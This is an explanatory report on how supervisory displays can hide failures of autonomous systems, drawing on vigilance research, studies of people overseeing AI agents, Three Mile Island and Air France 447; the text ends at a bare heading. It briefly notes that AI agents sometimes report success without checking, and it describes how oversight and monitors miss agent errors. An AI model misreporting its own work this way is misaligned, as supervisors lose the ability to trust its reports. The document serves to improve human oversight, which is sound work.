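# Monitoring displays that hide autonomous system failure from human supervisors

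## How a display can hide a failure from the person watching it

In power stations, airliners, ships and a growing share of office work, machines do the job while a person supervises them, usually through a display. A reactor operator cannot look into the reactor, and someone in charge of an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a database) cannot read every step of thousands of tasks. The display can look normal while the system fails. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a panel light led reactor operators to believe an open valve was closed. Misleading displays also contributed to the loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009.

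Here, a supervisor is a person who watches an autonomous system and is responsible for stepping in when it fails. An indication is anything on a display that gives the supervisor information about the system's state, such as a light, a number, a chart or a line of text. A summary display, or dashboard, is a screen that reduces many measurements to a few figures or colours.

### The chain from failure to action

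When an autonomous system fails, supervision works only if six steps succeed. An instrument or program must measure some sign of the failure, software must process the measurement, and the display must show the result. The supervisor must then notice the indication, understand it, and act before the harm is done. Each of these steps has been known to fail.

| Link | What has to happen | An everyday break |
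|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Something registers a sign of the failure | A boiler leaks carbon monoxide in a house that has only a smoke detector |
| Processing | The sign survives filtering and averaging | A heating app reports an average of 20 °C for a building while one flat sits at 12 °C |
| Display | The sign reaches the screen or panel | The bulb behind a car's oil-pressure warning has burned out |
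| Noticing | The supervisor sees or hears it | The fuel light comes on while the driver is hunting for a motorway exit |
| Understanding | The supervisor grasps what it means | The driver takes the engine warning for a reminder to book a service |
| Action in time | The supervisor can still do something that helps | The parking sensor starts to beep a hand's width from the post |

The supervisor deals with a failure only if all six links hold. If each held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the supervisor would deal with just over half of all failures (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

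Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) develop nearly the same chain in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, using a different approach. Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar that drew on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to keep its risks acceptably low, and it considers oversight effective to the extent that harm becomes less likely and less severe. In this framework, monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires that the overseer has the skill, authority and willingness to act, and that a workable action exists in the situation.

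The term "available" covers measurement, processing and display. Display designers do better to treat these separately, because a missing sensor, a bad average and a dead bulb need different repairs.

The framework also distinguishes layers of oversight. A radiologist who corrects one AI-written report works in real time, while a developer who looks for slow changes across many reports does what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. Some failures show up only across many cases, so somebody needs to review cases together. The team turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this exposed confusion over which of two overseers was responsible for what. The framework is a good checklist, but the team did not measure whether overseers went on to catch more errors.

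### Outright failure, degraded performance and drift

From here on, this report uses the example of an invented insurer, with invented figures. Its AI agent settles 10,000 claims in an eight-hour day, 97% of them correctly, while two supervisors watch. Then a form changes, and accuracy on the day's 400 flood-damage claims falls from 97% to 70%. Accuracy on every other kind of claim does not change.

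The insurer is dealing with degraded performance, meaning that the system still runs but does its job worse than it should. Decisions go out at the usual speed, and no error message appears, because no program has crashed. If the agent had crashed, that would be an outright failure, in which the system stops doing its job, the queue grows and customers start to phone.

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that can make its performance worse. The new form is drift in the inputs, and the wrong flood decisions are the resulting drop in performance. Drift and poor performance can each occur without the other, since an agent may handle a new form well, and a badly built agent may perform poorly from its first day.

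Some displays interrupt the supervisor with alarms. According to *Alarm Management*, by the safety consultancy exida, the industrial standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 require an alarm to be aimed at the operator, indicate something abnormal and need a timely response. A chime that marks the end of a batch of claims is therefore not an alarm. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than a person can handle, and the usual threshold is more than ten in ten minutes for one operator. Operators in a flood miss or ignore alarms that matter, according to *Alarm Management* (2022), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health. Two terms describe how far an alarm can be believed: the base rate is how often the condition it looks for occurs, and the predictive value is the share of alarms that are true.

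Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If the insurer's agent is well calibrated, nine in ten of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are correct.

A trace is the step-by-step record of an agent's actions shown to a person. For agents that write software, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) lists the usual contents as tool calls, their results, and a running commentary in ordinary language. In one of the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants found the existing trace design long-winded and missed small errors with large effects. A self-report is an agent's written account of its own work, typically a summary at the end. Traces and self-reports overlap because the agent also writes the commentary in its trace.

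The last term is the planted failure, a known fault that somebody inserts on purpose to see whether supervisors notice it.

### Why people watch reliable systems badly

Even when measurement, processing and display all work, the supervisor still has to notice the failure, and people are poor at noticing rare events on a screen. Psychologists call the ability to notice them vigilance. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to monitor one's surroundings and detect rare but critical stimuli.

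Research on how people's attention declines during long watches began in the Second World War. British airborne radar observers patrolling the Bay of Biscay missed more blips from German submarines as the watch wore on, even though they were trained and motivated. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory by having people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more gradually after that. It also reports that people miss more signals when the signals are rare, faint or brief, and when harmless events are frequent. A person monitoring ten thousand claims a day, nearly all of them correct, is therefore likely to miss some of the few errors.

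According to Klein and Feltmate (2025) in *The vigilance decrement*, Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Researchers still disagree about why performance declines. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from its background, want more evidence before they report one, or look away and daydream.

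Automation complacency has a different cause. It means checking a system less than its failure rate warrants because it has usually worked. Infrequent checking alone isn't complacency, since it can be sensible when the system rarely fails.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why better automation makes the supervisor's job harder. Designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator to do what they could not automate, which is to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and because something has already gone wrong by then, the out-of-practice operator has to be more skilled than average.

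Nobody can attend for long to a screen where very little happens, so an automatic alarm has to monitor the system. Bainbridge asked who then notices when the alarm is not working properly. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, if a computer has the job because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, no person can check its decisions as they come, and the supervisor can only judge whether they look acceptable.

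Bainbridge wrote that people can sustain effective visual attention for only about half an hour, and called monitoring for unlikely events humanly impossible. Mackworth found a smaller decline, about a tenth over that time, but Bainbridge's argument still holds with his figure.

Bainbridge writes that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it. The readings stay steady while the controller compensates more and more, and by the time a trend appears, the process may be beyond control. Bainbridge's rule was that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The insurer's agent breaks this rule because it still issues decisions at full speed while it is failing.

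### An experiment with a green light

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they regarded as the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people took part in two experiments on a PC flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to describe one of these experiments in detail, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

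Each participant kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in several tanks by hand while software monitored four gauges, which malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. When the software detected a malfunction, it turned on a red light and corrected the fault. When it missed one, the pointer on the gauge moved off centre but a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. Participants knew that the software was imperfect and that they were responsible for catching the malfunctions it missed.

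For one group, the software caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block: 14 of 16 (87.5%) for half the group and 9 of 16 (56.25%) for the rest. For the other group, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. The groups' performance did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. After the fourth block, people with the changeable software were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while people with the steady software caught far fewer. The experimenters switched the software off for the final 20 minutes, and the steady group improved but still did not catch up.

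When the software's reliability stayed constant, the level of reliability made no significant difference to how well people monitored it. People whose software missed nearly half of all faults watched it as badly as people whose software missed one in eight. Constant performance seems to have dulled their attention more than good performance did, which does not fit well with the idea that complacency is simply trust in a good record. Competing work also mattered. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when the gauges were the only task, people detected faults very efficiently, whatever the software's reliability.

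The green light meant that the software had found nothing wrong, but a busy person could easily take it to mean that nothing was wrong. People who missed a failure had not noticed the pointer, which showed the evidence on the screen each time. The experiment had a fault about every 40 seconds, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a real control room, where faults may be months apart.

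### Supervising AI agents

People who supervise AI agents can miss what an agent is doing, or see it and misunderstand it. Participants in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) watched the agent closely, but many lost track of whether it was running, stuck on an error, stopped or waiting for them. One did not realise that the agent had put four croissants in the shopping cart. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a split screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight participants described switching between the two, often missing actions as the screen changed. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, according to research reviewed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

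Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested that last assumption with 36 people, who each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct and sometimes visibly failed the automatic checks. In a third of the tasks, it contained a silent defect, an error that the checks did not catch. In one task, the code for a customer's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

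Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. They went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness explains little of this. But in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code, and in five more they checked for a plausible risk that was not the actual defect. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but misread it, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to repair it. The passed checks hid the defects from participants, as the green light had hidden the failure in the flight simulator.

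The 39% rate is specific to these defects and should not be generalized far, since it ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. It rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results, while their confidence barely changed. Practice may account for part of the increase.

A visible failure also seemed to make participants more alert, but only very briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had openly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds, the added alertness would be of little help at the insurer, where a supervisor who catches one wrong flood claim will usually see a string of correct claims next.

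## Tying every possible failure to a measured sign: Three Mile Island

The green light in the flight simulator and the passed checks in the coding experiment were accurate, but people read more into them than they contained. Part of the remedy is for the designer to list what can fail, and the measurement that would show each failure, before designing a screen. If no such measurement exists, the display will look the same whether or not the failure has happened.

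The accident of 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, shows what can happen when that list has a gap. A valve stuck open and drained cooling water from the station's second reactor for more than two hours. The operators believed it was shut, because its panel light showed the electrical command to the valve and no instrument showed the valve's position.

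### The reactor and its relief valve

In this type of reactor, pumps circulate water through the core in a closed loop. The loop normally ran at about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps water liquid far above its usual boiling point. The hot water passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, to make steam for the turbine. Boiling the feedwater also removes heat from the loop, so a loss of feedwater makes the water in the loop heat up and expand.

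A tank called the pressurizer connects to the loop. It holds water at the bottom and a cushion of steam at the top, and the operators used its water level to judge how much water the whole system held. The relief valve sits on top of the tank. When the pressure climbs too high, the valve opens and lets steam and water out through a pipe to a drain tank on the floor of the containment building. If the relief valve fails to close again, operators can shut the block valve, a backup in the same line.

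The core needs water even after the nuclear reaction stops, because the fuel still gives off about 6 percent as much heat just after shutdown as it did before.

### The first three hours

The feedwater pumps began to stop at 4:00:36 a.m., with the reactor at 97 percent power. The times below count from that moment.

| Time | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Feedwater stops, and two seconds later the turbine shuts down | The first alarm sounds |
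| 8 s | The relief valve has opened at 2,255 psi; the reactor shuts itself down | The crew begin the routine response to a shutdown |
| 13 s | Pressure is down to 2,205 psi, where the relief valve should close; it sticks open | The light shows that the power that opened the valve is off |
| 48 s | Pressure is still falling | The pressurizer level begins to rise |
| 2 min | Emergency pumps start automatically and inject about 1,000 gallons a minute | The level keeps rising |
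| 4½ min | Injection falls below 100 gallons a minute | An operator has cut it back, fearing that the system will overfill |
| 5½ min | Water in the loop starts to boil | The level rises further |
| 11 min | Escaped water has reached the building's sump | An alarm signals high water in the sump |
| 73–100 min | The main coolant pumps shake because they are pumping steam as well as water | Operators switch off all four to protect them |
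| By 134 min | The water has fallen below the top of the core | No instrument shows the level |
| 138–142 min | The leak stops | Operators close the block valve |
| About 200 min | Emergency injection resumes, for 18 minutes | Radiation alarms sound; the station manager declares a general emergency |

Accounts differ on when the leak ended. The Essex Corporation, a human-factors firm that studied the control room for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), put it at about 138 minutes into the accident. Other accounts give 142 minutes. Nobody established whose idea it was to close the block valve. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it, and that the crew did it because they could think of nothing else to try.

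In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped through the relief valve and the system's drain piping, more than a third of what the system could hold. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute, while the crew had cut emergency injection to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) concluded that full injection would have prevented damage to the core even with the valve stuck open. It estimated that the metal casing failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods.

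### A light that showed the command

An electric current opened the relief valve by working a small pilot valve, and the relief valve was supposed to close when the control system cut the current. The panel light showed only whether the current was on. When the pressure dropped, the control system cut the current and the light changed, but the valve stayed open.

A device's commanded state is what the controls have ordered it to do, and its actual state is what it is doing. The light showed the valve's commanded state, and the crew took it for the actual state. Watching the light more closely would not have helped them. The process leading from failure to action failed at the first step because nothing measured the valve's position.

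The plant added the light in response to an earlier failure, when this reactor's relief valve stuck open a year before the accident. Relief valves had also stuck open nine times at plants supplied by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, which had not told its customers. People at the plant knew about the problem from their own reactor, but they chose a signal that would look the same whether the valve closed or stuck. A command signal is tempting because it already runs through the control wiring, whereas a position signal needs a sensor on a hot, high-pressure valve.

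The light also made other evidence easier to dismiss. According to the Kemeny Commission, the operators relied on it and did not heed other indications. Having no light might have been better, because they would have had to work out the valve's position from those other indications.

### Flow and water level without an instrument

If water is flowing down a discharge pipe, the valve above it is open, whatever the light shows. No instrument measured the flow in that pipe, but the crew had a thermometer on it. One procedure treated a reading of 200 °F as a sign that the valve was open, and another required operators to close the block valve at 130 °F.

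The thermometer worked, and the pipe reached 285 °F. But a slightly leaking valve had kept the pipe well above 130 °F for weeks, and no one had closed the block valve. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, testified that the logs showed about 198 °F before the accident and that he remembered readings just over 200 °F. He recalled readings of around 230 °F that morning and attributed them to leftover heat, since the valve had opened briefly and the pipe would take time to cool. The operators also lacked adequate guidance on how hot the pipe should get after the valve opened. Because the plant had tolerated the small leak, its best sign of a large leak had become much less useful.

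Operators could also have checked the drain tank, since the escaping water went there first. Its panel was outside the main operating area and kept no trend record. After about 15 minutes, a disc designed to burst under pressure broke and released water from the tank. Anyone who checked the panel after that could see the current values but not the rise that came before them.

No instrument showed the water level in the core either. The operators inferred it from the pressurizer, which works only while the rest of the loop contains no steam. Leaving aside small changes in density, the relation is:

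water in the pressurizer = all the water in the system − volume of the rest of the loop + volume of steam in the rest of the loop

In normal operation the last term is zero, so a high pressurizer level means the system has plenty of water. Once the water boils, steam bubbles in the loop push water up into the pressurizer. If the system loses 10 barrels of water while 15 barrels' worth of steam forms in the loop, the pressurizer gains 5 barrels of water. The gauge at Three Mile Island correctly measured the pressurizer level, but that level no longer showed how much water was in the core.

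The operators' training made the mistake worse. It had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, or "go solid," because that makes pressure hard to control and may damage the system. Edward Frederick, who cut back the emergency pumps, testified that he had concluded from the rapidly rising level that they were injecting too much water. George Kunder, the technical superintendent, arrived at 4:45 and found a very high level with low pressure, a combination he had never seen.

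Another gap could have been closed without a new sensor. Water boils at a lower temperature when its pressure drops. It boils at about 650 °F at the plant's normal pressure, but at about 545 °F at 1,000 psi. The panel showed both pressure and temperature, but as the Kemeny Commission pointed out, nothing showed directly that the two together meant the cooling water was turning to steam. A computer could have looked up the boiling point at the current pressure, subtracted the current temperature and shown the difference, with zero meaning that the water was about to boil.

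Some instruments simply went off scale. A gauge that covers only normal operation stops giving information when the plant becomes abnormal, so the list of failures has to include the values each failure would produce.

### More than a hundred alarms

Within minutes the crew faced more than 100 alarms, far more than the usual threshold for an alarm flood, and had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. While designing the plant, the firm Burns and Roe had recognised that too many alarms would be dangerous, but it never solved the problem. Craig Faust, the other operator at the panel, testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it was giving the crew no useful information.

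A computer printed a log of the alarms. According to the Kemeny Commission, the printer fell more than an hour behind events and jammed at one point, losing part of the record. An operator checking the log for the order of events would have been reading about a much earlier stage of the accident.

A shift supervisor testified that even before the accident, at least 52 alarms were always lit in the control room. A lit alarm was therefore no evidence of trouble, and the crew had to remember which ones were normally on. The sump's high-water alarm, 11 minutes into the accident, was a correct and specific sign of a leak, but it came while the crew were dealing with all the others.

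### Display and training

The operators had enough evidence to diagnose the leak. Besides the pipe temperature and the sump alarm, the signs included falling pressure with a steady temperature, rising temperature and pressure inside the containment building, an unusually high neutron count from the core, and four violently shaking pumps. Many people therefore blamed them.

The Kemeny Commission agreed that inappropriate operator action was the main reason the incident became a serious accident, but did not think this explained the accident. It attributed the crew's confusion partly to training that was adequate at best for normal operation, confusing emergency procedures, and a failure to pass on lessons from earlier accidents. It also faulted the control room, which might be adequate for normal operation but was "seriously deficient under accident conditions", and operators could not see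 some key indicators. The Essex study attributed the crew's errors to equipment design, the presentation of information, procedures and training, not to deficiencies in the operators themselves. The two inquiries mostly agree on the causes, but the Essex study places less responsibility on the operators.

An earlier incident supports the view that the fault did not lie with one weak crew. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators also interfered with emergency injection. There were no serious consequences because the reactor was at only 9 percent power and the block valve was closed after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer then wrote a memorandum urging the company to send operators clear instructions, but it had led to no new instructions by the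 time of the Three Mile Island accident 13 months later. Davis-Besse does not settle whether the display or the training mattered more, because the two crews may have had displays and training with the same weaknesses.

It may be a mistake to divide the blame between the training and the display, because fixing either one could have been enough to keep the accident small. Even with the same bad panel, the crew would have saved the core if they had had a firm rule to keep injecting water while the pressure was low. They would probably have closed the block valve early, despite their poor training, if the indicator light had been driven by the relief valve's real position. A display designer controls only the display and should assume that training will sometimes fall short.

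Even when a failure is tied to an accurate measured sign, operators can miss the sign. On the same morning, two closed valves stopped emergency feedwater from reaching the steam generators. Each valve had a light that correctly showed it was closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. They took eight minutes to find the problem, though the delay had no significant effect on the outcome.

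### What changed in control rooms

After the accident, the NRC required plants to show the actual position of their relief valves, using either a reliable position sensor or a measurement of flow in the discharge pipe. This requirement directly addressed the misleading light, while two broader measures addressed the control room as a whole. *Experience in the review of utility control room design review* traces both broader measures to the accident investigations, which had criticised the NRC for concentrating on equipment and ignoring the people who ran it.

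One measure was a review of every control room, which required a standard. The Essex Corporation drafted guidelines after evaluating nine control rooms, and the NRC put the draft out for public comment before issuing its own version as NUREG-0700. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues published the fourth and current revision, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, in January 2026. NRC staff use it to judge the displays and controls of nuclear plants. Its 15 sections cover topics including alarm systems, automation systems and what happens when displays or instruments degrade. A new section covers how a crew's displays and controls work together.

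Someone designing a display for an AI system could borrow much of this. However, O'Hara and colleagues state that the guidelines cover human factors but not related matters such as instrumentation and control design. A reviewer can use them to judge whether a valve light is visible and clearly labelled, but someone else has to ensure that the light is connected to a suitable sensor.

The other measure was the safety parameter display system, a summary display that brings together the plant's most important safety readings. The NRC made it a requirement in November 1980 and clarified the details in December 1982. According to *Safety parameter display systems*, a retrospective in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, the display's stated purpose was to help operators determine the plant's safety status quickly and reliably.

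There is little evidence that the display helped. NRC staff began auditing the installed displays in 1985. Eckenrode, Lapinsky and Ramirez (1988), in *Lessons learned from the NRC review of the SPDS*, reported that the audits had found no serious safety concerns but many problems with the basic requirements. When the NRC evaluated the displays at 57 reactor units, it found that a large percentage did not meet its requirements. These audits tested compliance and did not measure whether crews with the display catch accidents sooner.

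An early simulation experiment tested operators' performance and found that they did better with a control panel alone than with the panel and an added safety parameter display. However, the panel was already a kind of safety parameter display and did not resemble the panels in real control rooms, so the result may mean only that a second summary gets in the way of the first. It is still a reason to test a new summary display before assuming that it helps.

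### The failure table, filled in for the insurer

The same exercise works for any autonomous system. The designer makes a table with one row for each failure, listing the physical or outcome evidence that it has happened, the indication that shows this evidence to the supervisor, and what the display would show if the sensor were wrong. For the relief valve, the evidence would be flow in the discharge pipe, and the indication would be a flow reading next to the valve's controls. If the flow sensor failed and read zero, the panel would wrongly indicate that the valve was closed, so the designer would want a second sign, such as a position switch, to show that it was open.

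For software, the sensor is usually a program or a person, such as a counter, a bank's record, or somebody who checks a sample. Here are four rows for the insurer's claims agent.

| Failure | Outcome evidence | Indication | If the sensor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money goes to the wrong person, or to nobody | The bank's record of the account that received it, matched against the account the customer had verified earlier | Payments confirmed, unconfirmed and mismatched | If the bank's record does not arrive, payments stay under "unconfirmed" |
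| Flood claims get wrong decisions | A claims handler decides 40 random flood claims a day without seeing the agent's answers | Claims checked, and disagreements with the agent | If nobody does the check, the display shows "0 checked" and no accuracy figure |
| Claims vanish without a decision | Claims received, minus those paid, refused or waiting | Claims unaccounted for | If the count of incoming claims stops, the figure turns negative, which is impossible and so exposes the fault |
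| Payments go out without a fraud check | The fraud service's own record of a result for each paid claim | Payments with no fraud result | If the record is unavailable, the display shows "unknown" in place of a number |

Designers are most likely to repeat the mistake made with the valve light in the first row. To pay a claim, the agent's software sends the bank an instruction, known as a payment call, and receives a success code, which means that the bank's computer accepted the instruction. Suppose the agent copies an account number from the wrong line of the new flood form. The number belongs to a real account, so the bank accepts the instruction and a stranger receives the money. A display that counts successful calls would show no problem. A written statement from the agent that it has paid the customer would be no more reliable if it were based on the same code, since agents sometimes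 report success without checking.

A successful payment call does not mean that the right customer was paid. The money still has to leave the insurer and reach an account, and that account has to belong to the customer. Even then, the amount may be wrong or the customer may not have been entitled to anything, so the table has a separate row for wrong decisions.

Better evidence usually takes longer to arrive or costs more. The success code comes back within seconds, the bank's record might take until the next day, and a complaint from an unpaid customer could take weeks. The insurer should therefore keep the success code on the display, because a failed call is a real and early sign of trouble, but label it "instruction accepted" instead of "paid".

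Checking the sample of 40 flood claims takes most of one handler's day, at ten minutes a claim, but it makes good and bad performance easy to tell apart. If the agent is right 97% of the time, about one decision in the sample will be wrong, compared with about twelve if it is right 70% of the time. The handler has to decide each claim without seeing the agent's answer, because otherwise a tired handler could just agree with it, and the display would show excellent accuracy even if the agent was often wrong.

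Designers tend to list the failures they have been thinking about, which may not be the most likely ones. Before 1979, the nuclear industry and its regulator concentrated on large pipe breaks. The Kemeny Commission noted that a 1974 government study had already shown that small leaks like the one at Three Mile Island were much more likely and could have the same consequences. By the study's figures, the United States had run reactors long enough to expect such an accident. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to list ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a form, before spectacular ones.

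No list of failures will be complete, so some rows should track a quantity that many different failures would disturb. The third row does this by comparing the number of claims received with the total paid, refused and waiting. If the two do not match, something has gone wrong, even if nobody foresaw the failure. A running balance of the water entering and leaving the reactor would have served the same purpose at Three Mile Island.

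A simulator study with licensed nuclear operators offers some support for this approach. It compared ordinary displays, which picture the plant's pipes and equipment, with ecological displays, which are built around the physical relationships that govern the plant, such as the balance of mass and energy. Operators did markedly better with the ecological displays when monitoring for unanticipated events. The displays made no difference to other kinds of task, so they supplement the table rather than replace it.

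Some rows can go in a daily report instead of on the main screen or an alarm, as long as somebody reads the report in time to act. Giving every row its own flashing light could produce another panel with 52 lights always on.

To fill in the last column, the designer imagines each sensor failing and works out what the supervisor would see. If a light goes dark when a valve closes, a burned-out bulb looks like a closed valve. The NRC later sponsored research on how degraded displays and digital instruments affect operators, and the resulting guidance went into the third revision of NUREG-0700. At the insurer, if the program that matches payments to customers crashed, the count of mismatched payments would stay at zero, as it would on a day with no mismatches. But the count of confirmed payments beside it would stop rising while the agent went on paying claims.

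## Marking information that is lost, stale or invalid: Air France 447 and two other accidents

A crashed program can leave a reassuring zero on the screen, so a display has to show whether the supervisor can still trust each value. Lost, stale and invalid information have each contributed to a serious accident. Information is lost when nothing arrives, stale when an old value stays on the screen after the true value has changed, and invalid when a value arrives but the instrument could not measure it correctly.

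### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Shortly after two in the morning, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the next few minutes from flight recorders recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

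The A330 calculates its airspeed from three pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked them, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, although the aircraft had not slowed down. Automatic thrust also disconnected, and the flight controls switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, computers keep a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall the aircraft. Alternate law removes that protection, so the crew has to rely on a stall warning. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is too steep and the wing loses much of its lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose.

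The co-pilot who was flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. At 2:10:51 a continuous stall warning began. The co-pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up, and the aircraft reached about 38,000 feet before it started to fall. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was dropping at around 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still high. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, and everyone on board died.

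The engines worked normally throughout. Icing caused the left-hand display to show a wrong speed for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 seconds and the right-hand display for at most 61 seconds.

### Messages that named only the consequences

Several computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed or had suddenly dropped, but each reported only the effect on itself. The aircraft's seven-line fault screen filled with entries about the loss of the autopilot, automatic thrust and normal law, but no entry mentioned the airspeeds. The list also changed quickly as the software sorted it by priority.

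Pilots learn to read this screen as soon as they have the flight path under control, because it should lead them to the right procedure. The second co-pilot read it aloud, in no clear order, while the aircraft was climbing. The BEA concluded that reading it took time and attention away from the flight path and provided nothing useful.

Naming the cause on the screen might not have saved the flight. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the second co-pilot said that they had lost the speeds, so he already knew what the screen left out. But neither pilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which the crew sets a fixed nose angle and thrust and ignores the speed readings. A useful message would have had to name the procedure as well as the fault. Even then, the title could be a problem. It refers to "unreliable" airspeed ("doubtful" in Air France's version), and some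 crews in similar incidents did not apply the procedure because they had no doubt that the speeds were wrong.

No message had shown which speed sources the computers had rejected, and this may also have led the second co-pilot to make a mistake. He switched the right-hand display to a different source just as its usual one was about to recover, so the display in front of the pilot flying showed a wrong speed for longer.

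### Guidance that came back by itself

The flight director is a pair of green bars in the middle of the main flight display that show the pilot where to point the aircraft's nose. The bars vanished when the speed data became inconsistent and came back by themselves whenever the software's conditions were met, which happened four times in about 40 seconds. The autopilot and automatic thrust, by contrast, stay off after disconnecting until a pilot presses a button.

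The BEA argued that the flight director bars became more credible because they disappeared and then returned. A pilot who has seen the bars disappear when the data were bad will reasonably take their return as a sign that the data are good. But the bars could return as soon as two measured speeds were similar, and two iced probes can give similar speeds that are both far too low.

The flight director bars also gave different guidance when they came back. Before the failure, they guided the pilot to hold the cruising altitude. After one reappearance, they guided him to hold a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, close to the aircraft's actual rate, and later a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Only a line of small text showed the change, and the crew never read it out. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning began, the bars reappeared and indicated a slight nose-up movement. The BEA thought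 the pilot flying had probably tried to follow the bars, but it could not be sure because the recorder did not store their position and investigators had to recalculate it.

The unreliable-airspeed procedure tells pilots to switch the flight director off. Apparently no crew did so in the earlier incidents that the BEA studied. A designer should not expect people to remember, in an emergency, to turn off a misleading part of the display.

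### Why the stall warning stopped during the stall

The stall warning compares the measured angle of attack with a limit that depends on the aircraft's speed. The angle sensors need enough airflow to read accurately. To prevent false warnings, the software treats their readings as invalid when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, so the warning cannot sound.

In the full stall, the aircraft was falling with its nose up, so the air met the forward-facing probes at a steep angle and the measured speeds fell below 60 knots. From then on, the warning followed this sequence:

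| What the pilot does | Angle of attack | Measured speeds | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the nose, and the stall begins | Past the limit and growing | Above 60 knots | Sounds for 54 seconds |
| Holds the nose up in the full stall | Over 40° | Below 60 knots, so the software rejects the angle readings | Stops |
| Lowers the nose, which is correct | Smaller, but still at least 35° | High enough again for at least one valid angle reading | Starts again |
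| Raises the nose again | Grows | Below 60 knots | Stops |

The stall warning came back when the nose was lowered, which was the correct action, and stopped when it was raised. The BEA found that on at least two occasions the pilot flying apparently reacted to the returning warning by raising the nose, and the warning then stopped. The warning started again ten times after the first long one. AINonline's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012) puts the total at more than 70, presumably by counting each repetition.

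The stall warning was silent both when the aircraft was not stalled and when the software could not determine whether it was, and the crew had no way to distinguish the two cases.

This flaw did not cause the stall. It first appeared almost a minute after the continuous warning had begun, when it was probably already too late to recover. But it made the captain's task much harder, because he returned to the cockpit at almost the moment the warning stopped. The altitude was close to what it had been when he left, and the display had no visual indication specific to a stall. He would have had to question two frightened colleagues to learn what had happened, and there was no time.

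Bad speed data had probably already cut the stall warning short once. Just after the autopilot disconnected, the warning sounded twice, for less than a second each time. According to the BEA's reconstruction, it should have continued for about two seconds longer and then sounded again. The angle of attack that triggers the warning is higher at low speeds, so the falsely low readings probably raised it above the aircraft's actual angle.

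### How much was training and how much was design

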